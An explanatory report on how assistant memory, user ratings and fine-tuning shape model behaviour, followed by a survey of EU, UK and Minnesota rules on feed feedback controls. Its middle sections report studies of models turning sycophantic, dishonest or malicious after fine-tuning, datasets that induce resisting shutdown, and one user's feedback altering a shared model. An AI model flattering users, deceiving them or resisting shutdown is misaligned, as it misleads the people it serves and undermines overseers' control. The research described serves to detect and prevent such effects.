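GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the cases with irrelevant memories, while one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 failed 91%. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, but the differences matter for predictability because a company can change the model without changing the memories it has stored. After an update, the vegetarian's memory could affect travel advice differently even if its wording stayed the same.

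Filtering out irrelevant memories also removes useful ones. In one test, the software gave the model only memories that were similar enough in meaning to the question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% reduced failures from irrelevant memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but increased failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. If someone asked about Lisbon, a strict filter would probably drop a note about their diet because it has little in common with the question, and the restaurant suggestions wouldn't account for it.

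For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of about 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile based on each student's conversations. The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 45% more sycophantic, Claude Sonnet 4's 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini's 16%. It had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or the newer GPT-5.1.

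In May 2025, OpenAI had no evidence of a broad link between memory and sycophancy. These results provide that evidence for some models, though GPT-5.1's results suggest that the problem is avoidable. Memory wasn't the whole cause, since conversations that had nothing to do with the student also made Llama 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9% more agreeable.

Memory can also make answers less accurate. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalised models sometimes repeat what a user has said instead of stating what is true. Simulated students who learned facts from a personalised model ended up knowing less than those who learned from an ordinary one.

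People are much better than language models at recognising when a memory is irrelevant. In one test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for models. When asked for a gift for a cat, one model leaned towards party ideas because its user liked lively reunions. Users who read the memories an assistant has saved about them may therefore misjudge how those memories will affect its answers, because they assume it will ignore facts that most people would ignore.

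### What people believe assistants remember

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of interviewees believed that an assistant forgets everything when they close the chat. Some people started new chats to get rid of an instruction that had gone wrong, which won't work if the instruction has been saved to memory. Others thought of memory as an extension of the model's training data, and many said they didn't understand it.

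Among the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?*, 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as memory or temporary chats. When they saw the memories ChatGPT had saved about them, they worried less about mistakes than about privacy and whether the memories were appropriate to keep. Some were glad to have ChatGPT remember a software project but uncomfortable with it using personal details in unrelated chats. Some said they might be more selective about what they told it. This could make its answers less useful, but they could now consider that when deciding what to share.

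*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 people who had shared information with an assistant and later wanted it to forget that information. Their 179 examples fell into 15 categories. Some were obviously sensitive, such as health and money, but others were harder to anticipate, such as expressions of low self-esteem or a conflict with a friend. Several people had tried to delete something and still doubted that it was "truly gone". Because the survey included only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, it doesn't measure how common that wish is.

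People may doubt a deletion even when it succeeds. In a later experiment by Xu and colleagues, one participant asked an assistant to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

### When a chat changes a feed

A remark to an assistant can also change what a person sees in other products. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements. The change didn't initially apply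 in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people couldn't opt out unless they stopped using the assistant, though they could adjust their feeds and advertising preferences.

This makes the effect of a remark much harder to foresee. Someone who asks Meta's AI for a vegetarian recipe because a friend is visiting probably isn't thinking about Instagram. If cooking videos and advertisements for meat-free burgers appear there a few days later, the person can't easily tell whether the chat or a video they had watched caused them. A typed request to "Your Algorithm" could change the feed in the same way, but the person would have asked for the change.

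Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show people advertisements and will tell them clearly if this changes. If subscribers connect their accounts, Gemini can use their Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history to personalise its answers, so watching several videos about barbecue might affect the advice about Lisbon. Jain and colleagues note that Meta's AI app likewise tailors its answers using activity on Facebook and Instagram.

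People can also move memories between companies' assistants. Anthropic lets people import memories from other assistants and export Claude's, and Google says in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that they can bring memories and chat history to Gemini. This saves people from starting again, but it can also carry over an old mistake about their diet.

### Editing a profile in plain language

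All three assistants now let people correct at least part of their profile in ordinary words. Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into a box on Gemini's summary page, and a message confirmed the change. The page also has a history of edits. ChatGPT users can highlight a passage in their summary and correct it. In Claude, a correction to a topic applies to every later conversation. People who let Claude save sensitive topics also get a notice each time it saves one, while they still remember what they said and can easily judge whether to keep it.

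It isn't clear how many people use such controls. Xu and colleagues built an assistant with the usual pages for viewing and deleting memories, and asked 15 people to imagine that they didn't want it to keep something they had just told it. Only three found the controls without help. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, 25 of whom had explicitly asked for a change to its memory at least once. The students in Jain and colleagues' study could delete any exchange they didn't want the researchers to have, and they deleted 14 of about 3,400. They may have had little to hide, but people won't necessarily delete things often just because it's easy.

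*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could require memory that people can inspect and edit, and stop companies from burying the controls in a settings menu. That would help the 12 people who couldn't find the controls, but they would still have to notice and remove each unwanted memory.

Xu and colleagues tried letting people set the rules in advance instead. Their system, FENCE, protects all 15 categories from their survey by default, and people choose which to keep protected. A language model checks each conversation for protected topics. If it finds one, the assistant can use the information in that conversation, but the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and normally deletes it after 24 hours. People can make exceptions.

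Twelve of the 15 participants found FENCE's memory easier to understand than the ordinary version, and many used the category names to predict what it would do next. But the researchers were testing their own design, and the sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether people would keep their rules up to date.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) asked disabled people what control they would want over an assistant's memory. Eight discussed choosing whether the assistant should remember each message, six discussed separate memories for different parts of their lives, and five discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from. The interviewer had suggested the first two ideas, which may have made them more popular.

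Broad categories can also block memories that people need. Some people who tried FENCE wanted it to forget health information in general but remember particular facts, such as an allergy. A traveller with a nut allergy who protects all their health information would have to mention the allergy again before asking where to eat in Lisbon.

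## Whether developers can predict what feedback will teach a model

A company can show people the notes an assistant keeps about them, but a shared model stores what it learns from ratings in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Requiring a company to tell users what their ratings will do therefore makes sense only if the company can find out. In April 2025, OpenAI didn't foresee that an update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make GPT-4o sycophantic. Researchers have been testing how well anyone can predict what training data will teach a model, and the results depend heavily on what they try to predict.

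### How insecure code changed answers about everything else

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one skill or style. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. The model then gave "stereotypically malicious responses to unrelated prompts", according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the work. The prompts were open-ended questions about subjects such as power, harm and society. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Betley's team discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stresses that such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it hasn't simply lost its safety training.

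Later researchers got the same effect with bad advice instead of bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice each answered 168 questions on other subjects, eight times per question. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

Other experiments found much less emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually mastered their task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and recommends comparing each result with the result of training on a similar but harmless dataset.

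Such a comparison can change the interpretation of a result. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on either secure or insecure code, then tried to provoke unsafe answers with attack-style prompts. The unsafe share rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after insecure code, but to 47.85% after secure code. Without the second figure, a developer would have blamed the security holes. (This doesn't refute Betley's result, because giving in to an attack is a different fault from volunteering malicious answers.)

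One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and fine-tuning can strengthen one of them. The OpenAI team found patterns of activity inside the model, which the team called "misaligned persona" features, and one of these largely controlled the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the likely origins of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). So the effect of a batch of feedback may depend on earlier training text that the product's users didn't write.

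This makes feedback hard to judge by reading it. Suppose thousands of programmers accept working code that contains a security hole they haven't noticed. A model trained on their decisions might learn only to write that kind of code, or it might also become slightly more like someone who would write it on purpose. The programmers' data would be much milder than Betley's, so the second effect might be too small to matter, but reading the code wouldn't show whether it was.

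The damage is at least easy to repair once someone notices it. The OpenAI team restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

### Can experts tell from the data?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in a commercial model. Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The data looked ordinary, and the problem was discovered only after the model's release. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

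Ye and colleagues tested whether experts could predict such effects. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers datasets of about 150 prompts and answers, and asked them which of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown, each dataset would produce in a model trained on it. Many datasets produced several of the eight, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time.

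The model's score is less impressive than it looks, because when it missed the behaviour a dataset was meant to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also produced. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, while random guessing would score 12.5%.

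The test was also harder than a developer's ordinary work in some respects. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, and the researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each one. A company's staff would have more time, and most of their data would presumably have less surprising effects.

The same OpenAI model did no better than chance on a different test. The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a named fault, such as sycophancy or deception. A forecaster's score is how often it rates a case in which the fault appeared as riskier than one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the best of 17 leading models scored 65%.

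Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. In their system, a language model searches the dataset and reports anything that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how strongly the data push towards the named fault and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combines these scores with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. The system rated the right case as riskier 80% of the time.

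When half of the test cases involved a new fault, the system classified 69.7% correctly. That is useful for deciding what to check, but not enough to approve or reject data automatically. In the original test set, faults appeared in only about 22% of cases. If the system is right 70% of the time both when a fault will appear and when it won't, then out of 1,000 such cases it would catch 154 of the 220 faults but also raise 234 false alarms. About 60% of its warnings would be wrong.

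### Finding the direction of a trait

Instead of reading the data, a developer can measure how a model responds to them internally. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Runjin Chen and others showed in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in these numbers, which software can find from a plain description of the trait. The model answers questions under two kinds of instruction, one that encourages the trait and one that encourages its opposite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the calculation:

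persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The developer can then score each training example before any training takes place. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the formula, in which position means how far the activations lie along the persona vector:

score = position of the training answer − position of the model's own answer to the same prompt

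Suppose a user shares a business plan, and the training answer calls it brilliant. That answer falls at 7 on the sycophancy vector, while the model's own answer falls at 3. The example's score is the difference, 4, so training on it should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer were already at 7, the score would be 0, because the training answer would be no more sycophantic than what the model already writes. Developers can average the scores over a dataset to forecast how much the trait will change.

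The scores identify harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues mixed harmless data with bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty mathematics, then ranked the examples by this and other methods. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case.

Deciding what score is too high is harder. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured 20 datasets of false statements, with five degrees of wrongness in each of four subjects. Within a subject, the more wrong the data were, the further they tended to fall in the direction of dishonesty (a median rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). But no single threshold separated the better datasets from the worse ones across subjects. A developer could therefore use these measurements to choose the safer of two batches of medical feedback, but not to tell whether either was safe enough.

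The vectors may also go out of date. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of a model's traits still holds after fine-tuning. A company that updates its model often would have to keep checking the vectors.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a related shortcut. They averaged a model's activations over a whole dataset, then added that average to the model's activations as it answered test questions, without training it on that data. This took about a fifth as much computing time as training. They used datasets that looked harmless but shifted a model's favourite animal, leader or place.

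| Answer the data affected | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but predicts almost none of the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result, but a developer with a new dataset wouldn't know which strength would predict best.

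### What people's choices reward

Chatbot companies often collect feedback by asking people to choose between two answers. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find out what such choices reward without first guessing what to look for.

Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference down into 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model looks at examples and gives each feature a description, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a statistical model estimates how each feature affects people's choices between answers of the same length:

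chance that answer A wins = σ(*α* + *β* × feature + *γ* × difference in length)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, *α* is a constant, and *β* and *γ* are the effects of the feature and the length. Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results as the average change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning.

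| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment, a dataset about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

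The LMArena refusals were often correct refusals of toxic requests, but people voted for the other answer. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, while random guessing would have scored 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most clearly went against refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss in general performance. In this case, the developer could foresee a harmful effect and prevent much of it.

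The sustainability result is a good example of people teaching a model something they didn't intend. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability wasn't relevant to the question. But a model could learn to avoid the subject even when someone asks about it.

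The same feature can also help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Jokes did well on Reddit and LMArena but badly in HH-RLHF. A company that mixes datasets could therefore get a result that none of the groups of users wanted.

Sycophancy varies in this way too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined LMArena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average than the ones they rejected. Ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. So a company can't assume that its ratings teach flattery, and would have to examine them to find out.

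The named features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, leaving some of what people rewarded unexplained. A model also may not learn every preference in its training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a public set of preferences, then trained the model and compared the results with their predictions.

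For features that mattered across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the model's answers changed. One prediction was that Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after training. For habits tied to a particular kind of prompt, the predictions accounted for 58% of the variation. The method still identified some odd habits, including more sycophancy about speculative physics and extra links in answers on sensitive topics. Many of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

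### Tracing an answer back to its training data

When a model has already misbehaved, a developer may want to know which training examples were responsible. The direct way to find out is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see what changes. This takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking its results by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

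Influence functions estimate how a training example would affect a model's behaviour without retraining the model. They calculate how giving the example slightly more weight would shift the model's internal numbers, and how that shift would change the behaviour. They also have to account for how the numbers affect one another, which is difficult in a model with billions of them. For a model with 7 or 8 billion, influence functions took Kowal and colleagues 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples. Scoring with persona vectors took 142 seconds, and a cruder version that ignores the model's own answers took 57. At those rates, a million ratings would take about 13 days, 39 hours and 16 hours respectively.

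*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies in which influence functions were unstable and became inaccurate on larger networks. Influence functions also tend to pick out examples that share words with the answer rather than its meaning. If a chatbot praises a foolish plan to sell candles, the top result might be a harmless text about candles instead of the thousands of compliments that taught it to flatter.

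Different methods can also attribute a model's behavior to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that gives the result they want. A company accused of training on harmful feedback could do this to argue that the feedback had little influence. An outside investigator would need to compare several methods, which requires access to the model and the data.

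Even an accurate explanation of a model's past behaviour may not help with the next update. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) observes that the examples that influenced a model most in the past aren't necessarily the ones it should be trained on next.

### Large datasets, single ratings and unexpected traits

Developers can now make useful forecasts about the average effect of a large dataset on a trait they have named. For some traits, they can also predict how far the effect will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

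Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that spreads out percentages near 0% and 100%, which makes the relationship a straight line. Suppose *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.8 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical answers were 84%, its rate of unsafe repair advice would be about 62%.

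Models that learned sycophancy on legal questions flattered people about as often on finance, security and sport. A company that rewards flattery in one kind of conversation should expect it in others. The line fitted to some models' results also predicted the results for a model left out of the fit, very well for sycophancy and less well for unsafe answers. But the developer has to train the model and measure it on one subject before predicting how it will behave on the others.

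Most of these experiments are also simpler than what companies do. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples at a time and didn't test reinforcement learning. Even if developers forecast the effect of each part of an update well, they could miss the combined effect, as happened with OpenAI's April update.

The effect of one ordinary rating is much harder to predict. Suppose that 100,000 ratings together raise a model's rate of sycophancy by five percentage points, and that the rate varies by one point between otherwise identical training runs. The average rating then contributes 0.00005 points, which is 1/20,000 of that variation. When Ye and colleagues repeated their training, some of their small datasets failed to produce the same side effect, so even 150 examples can have an unpredictable result. A method can rank ratings by their likely influence, which helps a developer decide what to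 remove, but a ranking is not enough to tell a user what their thumbs-up did.

The other main gap is traits that nobody has thought to measure. Persona vectors need a description of the trait, and Chen and colleagues' benchmark covers 16 named faults. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in April 2025 because it already knew about the problem, but it is much less obvious that anyone should test a set of business lessons for dishonesty. The methods of Movva and Bhalla can find patterns that nobody asked about, but someone still has to read the list and recognise which ones are dangerous. "Avoids mentioning sustainability" might look harmless, but it could matter when a user asks how to insulate a house.

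### Why a company might limit one person's influence

Some users can influence a model more than the arithmetic for an average rating suggests. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that feedback from a single ordinary user can change a model's behaviour for everyone, although companies have generally assumed that pooling many people's feedback dilutes any one person's.

A company therefore has a reason to limit how many ratings it counts from any one account. Suppose that 1,000 people rate ten answers each and one person rates 2,000. Without a limit, that person supplies a sixth of all the ratings. If the company counts at most 20 from each account, their share falls to 0.2%. The limit would also apply to a conscientious nurse who corrects hundreds of medical answers, and she might reasonably feel that the company was wasting her work. The company could make exceptions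 for people whose expertise it has checked.

The company also has a reason to keep some details private, such as how it selects ratings for training and how it spots suspicious ones. X gave a similar reason for withholding its ranking weights. But this secrecy makes it harder for honest users and outside researchers to check whether ratings have any effect.

Some information would help users without helping a manipulator much. A company could publish the limit on each account, so the nurse would know when to stop. It could also announce what each update changed, as OpenAI has promised to do, and report what people rewarded overall in the last round of ratings, for example that they tended to choose answers with headings and reject refusals.

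## Laws and codes that require feedback to have an effect

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what their feedback buttons do and how much to say about them. Some laws and codes now limit that freedom, chiefly for children's feeds. They impose three duties: to offer a control, to make it work, and to explain what it does. If a law requires only a control, a platform can comply by installing a button that does nothing. Users may not notice, since people in Vaccaro's experiment were more satisfied with a feed that had settings even when the settings were fake. A platform that only has to explain its button can keep one that has almost no effect, as long as it says so.

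### The European Commission's guidelines on children

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Under Article 28(1), any platform that children can use must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) explain what it expects under that article.

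The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission has promised to apply them when it judges whether a platform complies with Article 28(1). A platform that follows all of them could still breach the article, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively. The guidelines protect everyone under 18 and encourage platforms to extend the same measures to adults. They exempt most companies with fewer than 50 staff.

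Under paragraph 65, platforms should give priority to explicit feedback, which children give on purpose, for example by choosing topics, answering surveys, reporting posts or pressing buttons such as "Show me less" or "This makes me feel uncomfortable". They should use implicit signals, such as viewing time and clicks, only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors*, no regulatory framework had drawn this distinction before.

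Suppose a 14-year-old marks several dieting videos "Not interested" but watches others to the end. A recommender that relies on watch time will keep showing dieting videos. Under the guidelines, the "Not interested" feedback should count for more than watch time. But only 5% of the children in Ofcom's 2025 experiment marked a post "Not interested", so a feed based only on this feedback would use very little information about most of them. Under paragraph 67, platforms should also let children choose the topics that interest them most and least, both when they open an account and regularly afterwards, which partly addresses this problem.

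Paragraph 66 requires feedback to have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations. Platforms should permanently remove posts and contacts that a child has reported, and show fewer similar ones. "Direct" seems to rule out a button that only adds to a tally for staff to read. "Lasting" is hard to reconcile with a button like Facebook's 2022 "Show less", which lowered a post's score "temporarily". But the paragraph doesn't specify how long the effect must last or how large it must be.

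Under the same paragraph, platforms should let children reset their recommendations "completely and permanently". It isn't clear how this fits with lasting feedback. If a reset wipes everything the platform has learned about the 14-year-old, it could also wipe the requests to see fewer dieting videos. The platform would have to keep a list of reported posts and contacts through the reset, because it is supposed to remove those for good. The recommender would also start learning again after a reset, so the videos may return if the child watches a few.

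Under paragraph 67, platforms should explain why they recommended each post, including which of the child's signals they used. This explanation covers only past recommendations, so a child who learns that a dieting video appeared "because you watched three videos about calories" can guess that watching fewer would help, but still doesn't know what "Not interested" would do or for how long. When a child weakens a privacy or safety setting, platforms should warn of the potential consequences, let the child choose between a temporary and a permanent change, and make it easy to go back. A feedback button could come with the same information, but the guidelines don't recommend it.

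### Ofcom's code and the missing explanation

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to protect children, and Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* recommends ways to do so. A company that follows the applicable measures is treated as complying with the duties they cover, whereas following the Commission's guidelines doesn't guarantee compliance. A company may use measures other than Ofcom's, but it must then record how they meet its duties.

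Under Measure PCU E3, some services should let children give negative feedback on recommended posts. When a child does so, the service should remove the post from the child's feed and make similar posts less likely to appear. Other users mustn't be able to see who gave negative feedback or how many people did. The measure also covers adults who haven't proved their age. It applies to services with more than 7 million monthly British users, a recommender that children can access, and a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content other than bullying.

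E3 is clear about the rejected post but vague about similar content. Mozilla estimated that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations. A reduction that small still makes similar videos less likely to appear, so it might satisfy E3's wording, although a child would probably never notice it.

A separate measure, PCU F2, applies to large services with several risks to children. When a child blocks or mutes someone, or reports a person or a post, the service must explain what the action will do, whether it will notify the other account, and what else the child could try. The explanation must be prominent and easy for a child to understand.

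F2 also covers what Ofcom calls a "content restriction tool", a private way to give negative feedback that removes or demotes a post or others like it. The button required by E3 fits that definition, but F2 applies to the tool only if the child indicates that the post is harmful to children. Someone who presses a plain "Not interested" on a dieting video therefore gets no explanation under F2, even though the service must make the button work. Someone who mutes the person who posted the video does get one.

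The gap matters because pressing the button may affect more than the child expects. Under Ofcom's code, riskier services should also keep potentially harmful posts out of children's feeds, or at least make them less prominent, using whatever relevant information they have, including negative feedback given under E3. One child's "Not interested" could therefore help hide a post from other children. A woman interviewed by Li and colleagues avoided the button because she feared this kind of effect, and a British teenager would have some reason to share her worry.

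A service could close the gap by showing a sentence after every press. It could also ask why the child pressed the button, and F2 would then apply to anyone who answered that the post was harmful. A company that wants to avoid this extra duty therefore has a small reason not to ask.

### Article 27 and the main parameters

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to adults' feeds as well as children's. Platforms must set out the "main parameters used in their recommender systems" in their terms and conditions (quoted in Diab, 2024, *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*). They must say which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, users must be able to switch between them easily.

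Article 27 doesn't require a platform to have a "Not interested" button, or require an existing button to have any particular effect. A platform could list watch history, likes and negative feedback as its main parameters without telling users what a single press of the button does. Article 38 does require a control, but only from very large platforms, which must offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling.

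### The model bill and Minnesota's laws

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), a template for American states, would require platforms to let people say "expressly and unambiguously" which types of posts they want recommended or blocked, and then to take "all reasonable steps" to follow those preferences. Platforms couldn't make the service worse or more expensive for people who stated preferences. A user could sue for at least $5,000 per violation.

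The bill would also make platforms describe every input to their recommenders and sort the ranking weights into four groups by importance. Users could learn that "Not interested" was in the most important group, but not how pressing it once would change tomorrow's feed. Readers of Twitter's published code could not predict this either.

The Commission and the bill classify some feedback differently. The Commission lists "I don't like this" among the explicit signals that should get priority. The bill counts likes and dislikes as engagement, along with clicks and viewing time, and calls for the default feed to serve longer-term preferences that people express through surveys or settings. A platform that replaced watch time with thumbs ratings might come closer to following the Commission's guidelines but still not meet the bill's standard. OpenAI's experience with thumbs ratings gives some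 support for treating them cautiously, as the bill does.

Lawmakers have introduced versions of the bill in both chambers in Minnesota and in the Illinois Senate, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*, while a bill in Alabama borrowed some of its provisions. Minnesota's existing law, the Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), is different. It requires platforms to explain how they assess users' "expressed preferences" and how much weight these get compared with other signals, but it doesn't require them to offer a control or obey it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* mistakenly describes Minnesota as having passed a requirement for accessible controls.

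One of Minnesota's required disclosures could be very useful. Platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how it affected the amount of content people saw that went against their stated preferences. If YouTube tested a stronger "Not interested" button on a few thousand viewers, it would have to publish whether they saw fewer videos they had asked to avoid. But the law doesn't require companies to run such tests.

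The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, a 2026 act that takes effect in July 2027, could make children's feedback wear off sooner. It bans feeds based on personal information for children under 16. A request or selection doesn't count as personal information if the child makes it "during the current session". A 14-year-old in Minneapolis could therefore ask for fewer dieting videos tonight, but a platform that used the request to choose tomorrow's posts might be breaking the law. The act exempts settings that block age-inappropriate content, and a platform could try to use that exemption for lasting requests. In the EU, the same child's feedback is supposed to last. The Minnesota Reformer's *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children* (2026) reports that the Minnesota act passed by 132 votes to 2 in the House and 66 to 0 in the Senate.

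Minnesota also drafted health warnings for social media, one of which advises people to "Use tools (mute, unfollow, “not interested”) to change what you see" (MPR News, *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law*, 2026). The state's disclosure law does not ensure that choosing "not interested" will change what they see. The warnings were due to start on 1 July 2026, but *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (Hoggard, 2026) reported that day that the warning law was on hold.

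| Rule | Offer a control? | Make it work? | Explain its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines, for children | Yes | Yes, with a "swift, direct and lasting impact" | Partly, by explaining each recommendation |
| Ofcom's PCU E3 | Yes | Yes, by removing the post and reducing similar ones | No |
| Ofcom's PCU F2 | No | No | Yes, for blocking, muting, reporting and feedback marked as harmful |
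| Article 27 | No | No | Partly, through the main parameters |
| Model bill | Yes | Yes, by "all reasonable steps" | Partly, through inputs and weights |
| Minnesota's disclosure law | No | No | Partly, through weights and experiments |

No rule in the table tells someone who presses "Not interested" how strong the effect will be and when it will end.

### How a regulator could test "lasting impact"

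A regulator could check that a reported post never comes back by searching the platform's records. It is much harder to check that feedback has reduced similar posts, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and because feeds change anyway. The fairest measure compares accounts that pressed the button with otherwise identical accounts that didn't:

effect = 1 − (topic's share of the feed after pressing ÷ its share without pressing)

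Suppose dieting videos make up 20% of the feed for accounts that don't press the button and 4% the next day for accounts that do. The button has reduced their share by 80%. A month later, interest in dieting has faded and the shares are 15% and 12%, so the reduction is only 20%. A regulator that looked only at the accounts that pressed the button would see a fall from 20% to 12% and wrongly credit the button with a 40% reduction.

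The regulator would need about 2,000 recommendations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 12%, or more if each account's recommendations tend to be similar. A platform could easily collect that many, and outside auditors could do so with scripted accounts like those researchers have used on YouTube and TikTok.

A platform could get better data by ignoring a random share of real button presses, as Mozilla did with its placebo button, but it shouldn't ignore a child who asks to stop seeing videos about self-harm. It could run that experiment on harmless topics such as cooking, though the results might not apply to dangerous topics, which platforms may filter separately. Scripted accounts avoid the ethical problem, but they would have to pass as children.

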